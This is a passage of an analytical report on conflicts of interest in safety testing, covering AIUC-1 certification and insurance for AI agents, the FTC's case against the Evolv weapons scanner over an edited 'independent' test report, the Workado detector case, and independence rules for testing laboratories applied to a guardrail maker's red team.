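Sacra attributes the trend mainly to the work of approving a new supplier, rather than to the quality of the tests. A new supplier has to pass legal review, security checks and budget approval. A large bank that already uses Cisco could avoid most of that by adding AI security when it renews its contract. The bank would then get its guardrail and the tests of that guardrail from the same company, perhaps without anyone there having decided that this was a good idea. Buying the attack tests elsewhere would require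 another round of approvals, but the bank could keep its guardrail.

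## AIUC-1: one company writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds, as well as answering questions. AIUC doesn't sell guardrails, but it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass.

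Rune Kvist, Anthropic's first product hire, founded AIUC with Rajiv Dattani, who had worked in insurance consulting and at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At the launch, Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers because "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

### From scoping to insurance

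Suppose a software company makes an AI assistant for banks and wants a certificate because its customers keep asking for one. The audit usually takes four to eight weeks, and the whole process looks like this:

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Choosing which agent, tools and data to cover | The maker, with AIUC and the auditor |
| Gap analysis | Comparing the agent with the standard | AIUC |
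| Closing gaps | Adding filters, policies and procedures | The maker, with AIUC's help |
| Technical tests | Attacking the agent and looking for made-up answers, data leaks and unsafe actions | AIUC |
| Audit | Checking documents, code, settings and logs | An outside auditor |
| Certificate | Confirming for one year that the agent meets the standard | AIUC |
| Retests | Repeating the technical tests at least quarterly | AIUC |
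| Insurance (optional) | Covering losses that the agent causes | AIUC arranges it and an insurer carries it |

According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), the standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC updates it every quarter with advice from researchers, large companies that buy AI, makers of certified agents and sellers of AI defenses.

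The maker pays AIUC a yearly fee. In The Cognitive Revolution's November 2025 interview, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist confirmed that fees run from five to six figures, depending on the product. The maker also chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The founders said then that AIUC did the auditing itself. In February 2026 the accounting firm Schellman became the first outside auditor, and Sensiba has since received provisional accreditation.

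Bringing in outside auditors was an improvement, but AIUC accredits them, whereas separate national bodies accredit auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could lose its AIUC-1 work if it annoyed AIUC, or lose a client if it annoyed the maker. Schellman promises "no upselling or conflicts of interest" in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), but its February press release lists "certification guidance" among its services under the partnership, alongside collecting evidence and writing the report. That phrase may only mean explaining the rules.

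Once issued, the certificate can circulate as easily as a seller's test report. The *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows one in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1.

### AIUC helps to fix what it then tests

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article on the Alliance's website, describes AIUC's team working with clients to "remediate any gaps" before it runs the technical tests. If so, AIUC would be reviewing its own work. The article alone is weak confirmation, because Sigman works for Schellman, which had published the same text five weeks earlier.

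AIUC's founders confirm that the company helps clients fix the problems its tests find. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that one early client had only two or three employees, so AIUC had to work "in a much more hands-on way" to help it put safeguards in place and fix problems the tests had found. The largest client needed only a few hours of its own staff's time. Kvist said that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests. AIUC then helps the client add filters or monitoring, and the failure rate often drops by 90%.

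A drop from 25% to 2.5% is good for the agent's users, and a small company might never have managed it alone. But the 2.5% is weaker evidence than the 25%, because the people who chose the fixes knew which attacks had succeeded. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, reports that AIUC "re-tests those failure cases until they pass". Suppose 250 of 1,000 attacks succeed at first and the client's new filter stops 225 of them. If the filter mostly recognizes the wording of those attacks, 150 of a fresh set of 1,000 might still succeed. AIUC could check for this by holding back some attacks until the client had finished its fixes.

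The quarterly retests may partly do this, since AIUC adds new attacks from research and real incidents. A bank should ask for the latest retest as well as the certificate. When the interviewer also asked how AIUC decides it has tested enough, Kvist said it was a judgment call that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for. His answer is candid and probably true of most security testing.

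NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) reproduces a rule that bars ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers from selling advice on AI management systems, but the rule does not apply to AIUC-1. AIUC-1 clients could get advice elsewhere. One consultancy that advertises on AWS, for example, offers a gap analysis before the formal audit. Hiring a separate consultant would cost small companies more, because the consultant would have to learn about an agent that AIUC's testers already know.

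The bank also learns less from a pass than it may expect. Kvist said much of the standard is about disclosure and doesn't specify exactly what a company must do, because a hospital and a retailer can accept different risks. So two certified agents could have quite different failure rates, and the bank would have to read both reports to find out.

### The comparison with credit rating agencies

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the maker decides what to certify. A company could have a simple version of its assistant certified, then sell a bank a version that can also move money. He also objects that makers choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business and may promise a quick and easy audit to win it.

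Zeltser considers the third objection the most serious. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Zeltser considers credit rating agencies the closest precedent. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed bonds that later failed. A borrower who disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so each agency risked losing business by being strict.

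AIUC's clients pay for their own assessments too, but only AIUC can issue AIUC-1 certificates. That gives it somewhat more freedom to be strict than a rating agency had, at least until a competitor offers something similar. Clients can still shop around for an auditor, choose a different standard or do without one.

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC, that AIUC would lose money on a bad certificate because of the insurance, whereas Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation. The founders also cite fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia, who wrote building codes and inspected houses, and later insurers, who funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. In those cases, as Dattani describes them, insurers paid for the standards and the inspectors, but at AIUC the company being assessed pays.

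### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

Stan writes that "the certifying body also underwrites the risk". In insurance, "underwriting" can mean deciding whom to insure and at what price, or promising to pay the claims. AIUC's role is closer to the first. Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims, and Dattani said AIUC preferred this to having its own balance sheet. The arrangement isn't unusual. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes another managing general agent that specializes in AI liability.

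AIUC's exposure therefore depends on how the insurers pay it, and two descriptions of that differ. Dattani said AIUC's pay would be tied to the insurers' profit on the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. According to Why You Should Join, AIUC receives a commission on the premiums, typically most of such an agent's revenue, and possibly a bonus if claims are low enough and sales high enough.

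For example, suppose an agency can certify 60 companies under a strict standard or 100 under a lenient one. Each company pays $50,000 a year for certification and $50,000 for insurance. The 40 extra companies are riskier, and their claims exceed their premiums. Under the first contract, the agency gets 20% of premiums, or 25% if claims stay below 60% of premiums. Under the second, it gets half of the premiums left after claims.

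| Per year | Strict (60 clients) | Lenient (100 clients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premiums | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Claims | $1.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Agency's pay: commission and bonus | $0.75 million | $1.0 million |
| Insurer's share after paying commission and bonus | $0.75 million | $0 |
| Agency's pay: half of the profit | $0.75 million | $0.5 million |
| Agency's certification fees | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |

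The insurer wants the strict standard. An agency on commission earns more from the lenient one, even after losing its bonus. Sharing the insurance profit, as Dattani described, gives the agency a reason to be strict, since leniency costs it $250,000 of that profit. But leniency also brings in $2 million more in certification fees, and testing 40 more clients would probably use up only some of that. With these figures, premiums and claims would have to be eight times as large before the lost profit cancelled out the extra fees.

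AIUC's real figures could be very different, so this doesn't prove that the company gains from being lenient. But it does mean the founders' reply works only if the insurance business is large compared with the certification business. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but only the riskier uses to need insurance. AIUC faces no claims over a certified agent if the agent's maker buys no insurance.

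Kvist's better argument is that if losses are large, insurers will stop working with AIUC and it will go out of business. In the example, an agency on commission earns $3.75 million a year by being strict and $6 million by being lenient. A lenient agency that lost its insurers and closed after three years would have earned $18 million. A strict agency would pass that total before the end of its fifth year. Founders who want to build a lasting company, as AIUC's say they do, should therefore be strict. But rating agencies also had a long-run interest in their reputations before 2008.

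Public accounts also make it hard to tell which insurers would withdraw. Stan names Lloyd's of London, a market where separate groups of investors, called syndicates, take on risks, but doesn't name a syndicate. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that "leading insurers" back the policy of ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. A bank relying on the insurance should ask to see the policy, including the insurer's name.

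### Claims that are rare, slow or outside the policy

Selling insurance gives a certifier a reason to be strict only through claims, and large claims may be rare. Suppose 100 insured agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a large claim under a strict standard, and a 2% chance under a lenient one. The strict certifier should expect one large claim a year and the lenient one two, but the lenient certifier still has a 40% chance of seeing one or none. A single good year is therefore weak evidence about the standard.

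Claims can also take years to resolve. Dattani recalled that early disputes over whether policies covered cyberattacks moved slowly through the courts. The first policy based on AIUC-1, which ElevenLabs announced in February 2026, is less than a year old. Commission is paid with the premium, long before anyone knows whether the test was any good. AIUC has suggested policies that pay a fixed sum as soon as a defined failure occurs, without a lawsuit. That would speed up payment, but someone would have to decide whether the failure had occurred, and AIUC would be a poor choice if it earned more when claims were low.

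Insurers have little data on past losses from AI, so they rely on tests. According to Why You Should Join, the audit report is one of the main inputs to the policy's price. The insurer has its own money at stake but no independent assessment of the agent, so if AIUC's attacks miss a weakness, the insurer will probably miss it too and set the premium too low.

Some harm never leads to a claim. If a bank's assistant gives 20,000 customers bad advice that costs each of them $100, the total is $2 million, but few of them will sue or even notice. Other losses exceed the policy's limit. AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million, and Neely reports the company's premise that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage, of which the policy would pay at most a quarter. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that there would be nobody left to sue if AI wiped out humanity.

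Kvist accepts that private insurers can't carry the largest risks and cites US nuclear power as a model. Plant operators must buy insurance, but the government takes over above a limit that Kvist put at $15 billion. AIUC's standard also covers some harms to society, such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks, although individual buyers often care little about them. The company deserves credit for including these harms, since they have little to do with insurance claims. But Zeltser says the requirements covering them are among those a client can sometimes meet with documents alone.

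### A joint offering with the accountants' institute

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy, the institute's own magazine, describes it as a pilot and expects the full launch in early 2027.

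The combination is useful because AIUC-1 tests how an agent responds to attacks, which SOC 2 reports normally leave out. AIUC-1 also gains the backing of an established professional body, which partly answers Zeltser's complaint that its authority comes only from AIUC.

It does less to reduce the conflicts of interest. Companies choose and pay the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports, and Zeltser's worry about quick and easy audits comes from SOC 2. If AIUC continues to run the technical tests, the accountants' independence rules won't bind AIUC. The pilot would be a good time to try having a second tester repeat a sample of AIUC's attacks.

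Accounting firms may also have a conflict of interest. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 tests, and called this "independent validation". If KPMG offers the joint certification, it will assess clients against a standard whose owner certifies KPMG's product.

### Compulsory insurance instead of chosen auditors

AIUC's founders want insurance to keep a certifier honest. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the research group Institute for Law and AI, criticizes proposals to have AI developers choose and pay licensed verification bodies. It argues that the law should instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake.

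That would fix two weaknesses in AIUC's arrangement. Every developer under the law would have insurance, whereas AIUC's clients can get the certificate without buying a policy. A company that pays the claims would also make the decision about a developer's risk. In the invented example, that company is the insurer, which earns nothing under the lenient standard.

The proposal assumes a lot about insurers, however. They would have to judge developers themselves, or at least check the work of any agency they hired. If they paid an agency like AIUC a commission to judge developers, the old incentive would return. They would also need enough capital to cover a very large loss, or a government willing to cover losses above some limit.

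Liability insurance also pays only when the developer is liable. Stan notes that product-liability law applies to the developer of an AI agent only if a court accepts that an autonomous system is involved. Until courts or lawmakers settle such questions, an insurer might charge a careless developer very little because the insurer expects to win the lawsuits.

Developers would still choose and pay their insurers. An insurer that charged too little would eventually lose its own money, which is a stronger check than rating agencies faced. But in a new market where claims are slow to arrive, insurers eager to grow could charge too little for years before finding out. A developer that bought insurance only because the law required it would also look for the cheapest policy, which would probably have the most exclusions. The law would therefore have to specify what the policy must cover as well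 as how much.

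## Evolv: an AI weapons scanner, its test report and the regulator

Insurance makes a weak safety test costly only when someone suffers a loss that the policy covers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can also pursue a seller for the safety claim itself. Its best-documented case about an outside test concerns Evolv Technologies, which sells a scanner meant to detect guns and knives. The scanner isn't an AI defense, but a records request made public more than 1,000 pages of documents, which give outsiders a rare view of what passed between a seller and its tester.

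### What Evolv claimed

People walk through the Evolv Express scanner without stopping or emptying their pockets. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what they carry, and software that Evolv describes as AI separates weapons from phones and keys. According to the FTC, schools made up half of Evolv's business, with scanners in over 800 schools across 40 states. WCNC Charlotte reported that the school district in Charlotte, North Carolina, had spent roughly $16.5 million with the company.

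Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". On its website, the company promised "weapons-free zones". It also advertised that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labor costs by 70%.

### What the testers found

In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a soccer match in Columbus, Ohio. Three security professionals, whom Evolv says it did not pick, scored the scanner from 0 to 3 on a list of 41 functions.

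NCS4 wrote two reports. The 25-page public one came out in March 2022 and gave Express 2.84 out of 3. The 52-page private one included results by type of weapon. The university released the private report, apparently by mistake, to IPVM, a security equipment research firm, which shared it with the BBC.

| Item carried through | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Many types of gun | None missed |
| Micro-compact pistols | 8% missed |
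| Large knives | 42% missed overall, and some types missed every time |
| Certain metal pipes, usable in bombs | Mixed |
| Metals other than iron and steel | None detected, according to an evaluator's comment in the first draft |

BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the knife figure comes from 24 walkthroughs, so Express must have missed knives in ten of them. 10TV's *Investigation finds next-gen weapons detection systems used by schools, stadiums may miss* gives the same percentage from its own reading of the private report. IPVM puts the miss rate at 47%, perhaps because it averaged the rates for different knives instead of pooling the walkthroughs. Express missed the small pistol twice, and an 8% miss rate implies about 25 attempts. One evaluator noted that Express had caught every small pistol until the testers made the task harder.

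Because the samples are small, ten misses in 24 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 22% to 63%, and two in 25 with a rate of about 1% to 26%. The testers also used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, so a venue that chose a lower one to avoid false alarms would probably have missed more.

The public report included none of this. It gave a single score of 2.7 for weapons made of iron or steel, which was the average of eight scores. One of the eight was a 1.3 for knives, so the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. The knife score had even less effect on the overall result. IPVM reports that knife detection carried no more weight than a tablet icon that turns red when the connection drops. If all 41 functions had equal weight, a score of zero for knives would have lowered the overall result from 2.84 to 2.81.

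The testers also didn't try laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, although laptops cause many of the false alarms in schools.

### Evolv's part in the report

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* is openly hostile to both organizations, but it quotes their emails at length. NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the test criteria in July 2021, and Evolv kept revising the criteria until the day before the test. When the list of criteria looked short, an NCS4 director invited Evolv to add "anything you find yourself frequenting during demos". A draft contract names Evolv as the test's sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs estimated the test's price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a list price of $10,000 each.

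The report then went through at least 14 drafts. BBC News found that an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". Another edit changed "will" to "may" in a warning about umbrellas and similar objects causing false alerts. The public version also lacks the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency to potential customers".

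On the day of publication, an Evolv executive called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" in a post on Evolv's website. Evolv's press release that day did mention that the criteria "were developed in cooperation with the NCS4", so a careful buyer could have learned about some of this cooperation.

Evolv did not dispute the private results. It told IPVM that companies normally comment on such drafts and that it had never asked for changes to the scores. However, IPVM reports that Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4, a day before publication, whether it could delete the 2.3 score for the audible alarm. NCS4 refused. It said that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, had not edited any ratings, and had let only the evaluators change their own comments. Evolv had advertised the report as "third party validation", but NCS4 said that its reports are "not research output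 or a validation of capabilities".

The company's main defense was that publishing the scanner's weak spots would help attackers. That is a good reason not to name the knives that got through, but a weaker reason to withhold the miss rate, which BBC News published without naming any knife. Evolv also said it told customers about the limits privately and showed the full report to those who asked and signed a nondisclosure agreement. Showing the report on request works only if buyers know it exists. Columbus City Schools did not receive the report before buying scanners, and officials in Charlotte could not say when they had learned of the results.

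On 31 October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife past the scanners and stabbed another student. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC, and more than nine according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The victim later sued Evolv, and his lawyers cited the "fully independent" report, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). It's unclear whether the report misled Utica's school board, which bought the scanners the month the report came out.

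### The FTC's allegations

The FTC filed its complaint on 26 November 2024, together with a settlement that Evolv had already signed. No court has ruled on whether the complaint's allegations are true.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the two counts, the first of which accuses Evolv of false and unsupported claims about how well Express works. The FTC alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that its false positive rate was as high as 50% at higher settings. In a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC also argued that calling Express a "weapons detection" system instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

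The second count, on the NCS4 test, alleged that Evolv advertised the tester as independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored luncheons. Ferguson's summary doesn't mention a fee for the test itself, so the evidence for that fee is IPVM's reporting.

The first count relies on a basic rule of US advertising law that a seller needs adequate support for an objective claim before making it. The rule covers "cuts labor costs by 70%" but not "A better way to feel safe", which is too vague to need support. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim is false. If a guardrail maker advertised a 93% detection rate without having tested its product, it would break the rule even if a laboratory later measured the same rate.

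### What the settlement required

A federal court approved the order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), has three main parts:

- Evolv may not make misleading claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs, its use of AI or "testing, or the results of any testing". It must have competent and reliable evidence for such a claim at the time it makes it.
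- Evolv had to tell certain schools that they could cancel their contracts within 60 days. They would owe no further fees after the cancellation took effect, but the order did not entitle them to refunds.
- Evolv must keep its advertisements and customer complaints on file, and had to send the FTC a sworn report on its compliance after a year.

The right to cancel covered only schools that had signed up between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. It excluded those that had bought 15 or more scanners, added scanners more than 45 days after first using them at a school, or first run a pilot of at least 30 days. Evolv (2024) put the number of scanners affected at about 237. Utica's board bought its scanners in March 2022, apparently just too early to qualify.

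The exclusion for pilots probably reflects the idea that these schools knew what they were buying, but a pilot mostly reveals false alarms. A school learns about a missed knife only if someone finds it another way, as in Utica, where staff found three more knives because people reported them.

The commissioners all voted for the settlement, but they disagreed about whether the FTC had the power to require even this limited right. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the FTC could not rewrite contracts under the section of the law it was using. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use that section to recover money. Ferguson thought a ban on collecting future fees was still permissible, though "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Neither thought the FTC could have obtained refunds under that section.

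Evolv said afterward that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only how past marketing had described them, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. That is hard to reconcile with an allegation that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

### Evolv since the settlement

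Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping their scanners. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares at the time, so it stood to gain from good news about the company. The report is still plausible, because a school that cancels has to pay for something else. Utica's superintendent had told the BBC that the district couldn't afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools.

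Investors also sued, alleging that Evolv had overstated how well its products worked. A court consolidated their case in December 2024, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

Evolv lists later outside tests of Express by the National Safe Skies Alliance (2024), a Department of Homeland Security laboratory (2025) and Metrix NDT (2024), a company that Evolv commissioned. The first two reports are available only to "authorized entities", and Evolv shares the third under a nondisclosure agreement, so parents and students still can't see a miss rate for knives. In July 2026, Evolv's *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* still cited NCS4's test as third-party, though it also said that no product "will stop all threats, all the time".

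### Workado's 98%

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado was simpler. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as over 98% accurate on all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC cited independent testing that found it 53% accurate. The FTC's order bars accuracy claims made without competent and reliable evidence. It became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025).

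Sources differ on what the 53% measures. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) presents it as accuracy on general-purpose content and quotes the FTC's comparison with a coin toss. In Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), 53.2% is the share of AI-generated text that the detector identified correctly. If the detector caught 53.2% of AI texts and wrongly flagged only 5% of human ones, it would be right 74% of the time on an even mix, much better than a coin toss. The comparison is fair only if the detector also flagged about half of the human texts. The advertised figure looks overstated under either reading, since even a detector with no false alarms would reach only 77% on that mix.

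Workado's 98% figure may have been accurate for a narrower range of text. Workado hadn't built the underlying model, which had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. The FTC alleged that the company never checked whether the model was as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers submitted. If Workado had advertised 98% accuracy on scholarly abstracts, and had a test to support it, the FTC would probably have had no case.

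### What this kind of enforcement can reach

The FTC can punish a false or unsupported claim, and the second count against Evolv suggests that it will also treat a seller's hidden role in an "independent" test as deceptive in itself. That could affect guardrail makers that commission tests. The order also makes any future claim by Evolv about test results riskier.

But the FTC didn't act until 32 months after Evolv began advertising the NCS4 report, and by then hundreds of schools had the scanners. Publicity worked faster, as Evolv dropped "weapons-free zones" from its website within months of the stabbing and the BBC's first report, although it denied that criticism was the reason. The FTC also doesn't test scanners or guardrails before companies sell them. Its orders don't specify how many knives or attacks a good test needs, and lawyers are still working out what counts as reliable evidence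 for claims about AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

The FTC has more difficulty acting against claims that are true but rest on selective measurement. It can act against a literally true advertisement that creates a false impression, and its order against Evolv covers implied claims. But NCS4 did give the score of 2.84, and the second count, as Ferguson describes it, challenges what Evolv said about the tester, not the score. If Evolv had disclosed its role and advertised the same average, that count would have been much weaker, and schools still wouldn't have seen the 42% figure.

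## Independence rules for testing laboratories

The FTC acted against Evolv only after schools had bought the scanners. Rules about who may run a safety test apply earlier, and some are decades old. They differ on whether a company may test its own products.

Suppose a guardrail maker employs ten people to attack AI systems. This red team tests the company's own guardrail before each release and also tests rivals' guardrails. The company offers both sets of results to buyers such as the bank. The testers are skilled, and nobody has told them to go easy on any product. Three of the five rules below cover workplace equipment, children's products and cryptography rather than guardrails, but their wording makes it fairly easy to work out how they would apply to this team.

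### ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory manage its conflicts

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard that accreditation bodies use to judge testing laboratories. Under its current edition, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), a laboratory "shall not allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality". It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality and be able to show how it eliminates or minimizes any it finds. A note lists possible sources of risk, including ownership, shared management, contracts, marketing and sales commissions.

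The standard's impartiality clause doesn't require laboratories to be independent. It defines impartiality as objectivity, meaning that conflicts of interest either don't exist or "are resolved" so that they don't harm the work. ISO/IEC took this definition from a standard for certifiers but deleted "independence" from its list of related terms, probably because the laboratory standard covers every organization that does laboratory work. That includes a steel mill that checks its own steel, which needs accurate measurements as much as a commercial laboratory does.

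The red team could therefore become an accredited laboratory, and the clause would not stop it from testing rivals' guardrails. It would have to record the risks that arise because its employer gains when the employer's guardrail scores well and when a rival's scores badly. It would also need countermeasures, such as choosing the attacks before anyone sees a result and keeping testers' bonuses separate from sales.

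Accreditation bodies check these measures, but within limits. European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality* answers a question about whether a national body may declare certain ties between a laboratory and its clients unacceptable in general. It doesn't grant that power. Under its guidance, assessors should not judge the laboratory's method for assessing risks, but should raise a finding if the laboratory has missed or misjudged a risk "and there is a proof that it affects the impartiality". An assessor could easily see that the red team reports to the head of sales, but would have much more trouble proving that this affected its work.

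### ISO/IEC 17020 now has two types of inspection body

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, may suit red teaming better than a laboratory standard, because inspection often relies more on professional judgment than laboratory testing does. A2LA, a US accreditation body, already uses it to accredit the firms that assess the security of cloud services for the US government's FedRAMP program.

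The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorted inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies were independent, type B bodies inspected only for the organization they belonged to, and type C bodies had similar ties but could also work for outsiders. The March 2026 edition has only type A and "type non-A", a change that ISO (2026) presents as a way to reduce ambiguity. Inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, so buyers may see the old types until 2029.

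NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the new requirements for inspection bodies. A type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects "or similar competitive items". It also may not belong to a company that does any of these things, or have ties to one, through owners, board members, managers or contracts, that could influence an inspection.

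The words "similar competitive items" cover rivals' products too. A guardrail maker's red team therefore can't be type A for any guardrail, because its employer benefits when a rival's product scores badly as well as when its own scores well.

The team could still qualify as type non-A. The company would have to separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and nobody could both design and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allowed it. The second restriction covers only "the same item", so an engineer who built the company's guardrail could inspect a rival's without violating that restriction. The duty to separate responsibilities or the general duty of impartiality might prevent this, but the wording is open to dispute.

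An inspection body can also hold different types for different work. For example, Gray Swan would presumably be type non-A when it inspects guardrails, because it sells one. A language model isn't obviously a "similar competitive item" to a guardrail, so Gray Swan might claim type A for its tests of models, though its safety training for models would count against that claim. A bank that receives an inspection report should therefore ask which type applied to that inspection.

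### OSHA requires complete independence, with an exception

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognizes laboratories that test and certify certain equipment for use at work. Its rule *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) removed the names of specific laboratories from its regulations and defined the requirements for a recognized laboratory. The current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the laboratory to be "completely independent" of employers who must use tested equipment and of "any manufacturers or vendors of equipment or materials being tested".

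A laboratory that certifies products must be financially independent of their makers, sellers and users because, as OSHA (1995) explained, an approval is only as credible as the organization that analyzes the evidence and makes the decision. The laboratory may still use a manufacturer's own test data, since OSHA never intended a rigid barrier between laboratories and manufacturers.

The red team would fail this rule on its own guardrail, and very probably on rivals' guardrails too, because its employer makes products of the kind that need certification. The company could still send its attack records to an independent laboratory, which would analyze them and decide on certification. The laboratory would have to guard against selective reporting. If the red team ran 1,000 attacks and passed on only the 900 most favorable results, even a perfect analysis of those 900 would be misleading. Rerunning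 a random sample of them wouldn't reveal the missing 100, so the laboratory would also need to run its own attacks.

In practice, OSHA has been somewhat flexible about requiring laboratories to be "completely" independent. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about renewing one laboratory's recognition, OSHA made a preliminary finding that the laboratory was not completely independent. The notice adds that, under OSHA policy, a laboratory that isn't free of commercial and financial pressures may still keep its recognition. That policy comes from a 1999 directive, *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines*, which OSHA has since archived, so the terms of the exception may have changed.

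### Firewalled laboratories for children's products

US law requires makers of many children's products to have a third-party laboratory test samples before importing or distributing the products. The samples must be the product itself or "identical in all material respects" to it. The bank's report on version 3.1 of its guardrail might well have failed such a requirement once the seller shipped version 3.4.

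A 2013 rule, also on GovInfo, explains who counts as a third party. The maker of a product that the laboratory assesses may not own, manage or control the laboratory. There is one exception, for a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts as "firewalled". According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the Commission must first find that using the maker's laboratory would give consumers "equal or greater" protection than using an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures that:

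- protect its results from undue influence by the maker or anyone else with an interest in them;
- notify the Commission immediately if anyone attempts such influence;
- let people report allegations of it to the Commission in confidence.

An applicant must submit the written policies behind these procedures, under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. It must also hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, according to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC recognizes 'firewalled' Conformity Assessment Bodies*, which reports that the Commission approved four more firewalled laboratories in one vote. The law evidently requires more than ISO/IEC 17025 risk management when the maker owns the laboratory.

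Manufacturers also have duties, whichever laboratory they use, although the other four rules mostly bind the laboratory. They need a written policy against undue influence, and the relevant employees must take training and sign a statement that they did, according to CustomsMobile's *Undue influence*. If a similar rule had covered weapons scanners, Evolv would have had to train the staff who edited NCS4's drafts. The training might not have changed their behavior, but Evolv would have struggled to call the edits routine if its own policy forbade them.

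A February 2013 statement on the CPSC website accuses the Commission of overreacting to a "hypothetical problem" by supervising in-house laboratories so closely. It argues that the statute already required an extensive extra review of any laboratory that a manufacturer owns, manages or controls. The point about duplicated rules is fair, but outsiders would rarely hear of pressure inside a company, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is hypothetical.

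The red team could test its employer's guardrail under this system if the Commission approved the firewall. Read literally, the definition of a third party concerns only the maker of the product under assessment, so a red team that tested only rivals' guardrails would count as an ordinary third party and need no firewall. Lawmakers were presumably more worried that toy makers would pass their own unsafe toys than that they would fail competitors' safe ones.

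A firewall also works better against direct pressure than indirect pressure. A tester whose manager asks them to delete a successful attack can report the request, but a tester who notices that strict testers don't get promoted may have nothing specific to report.

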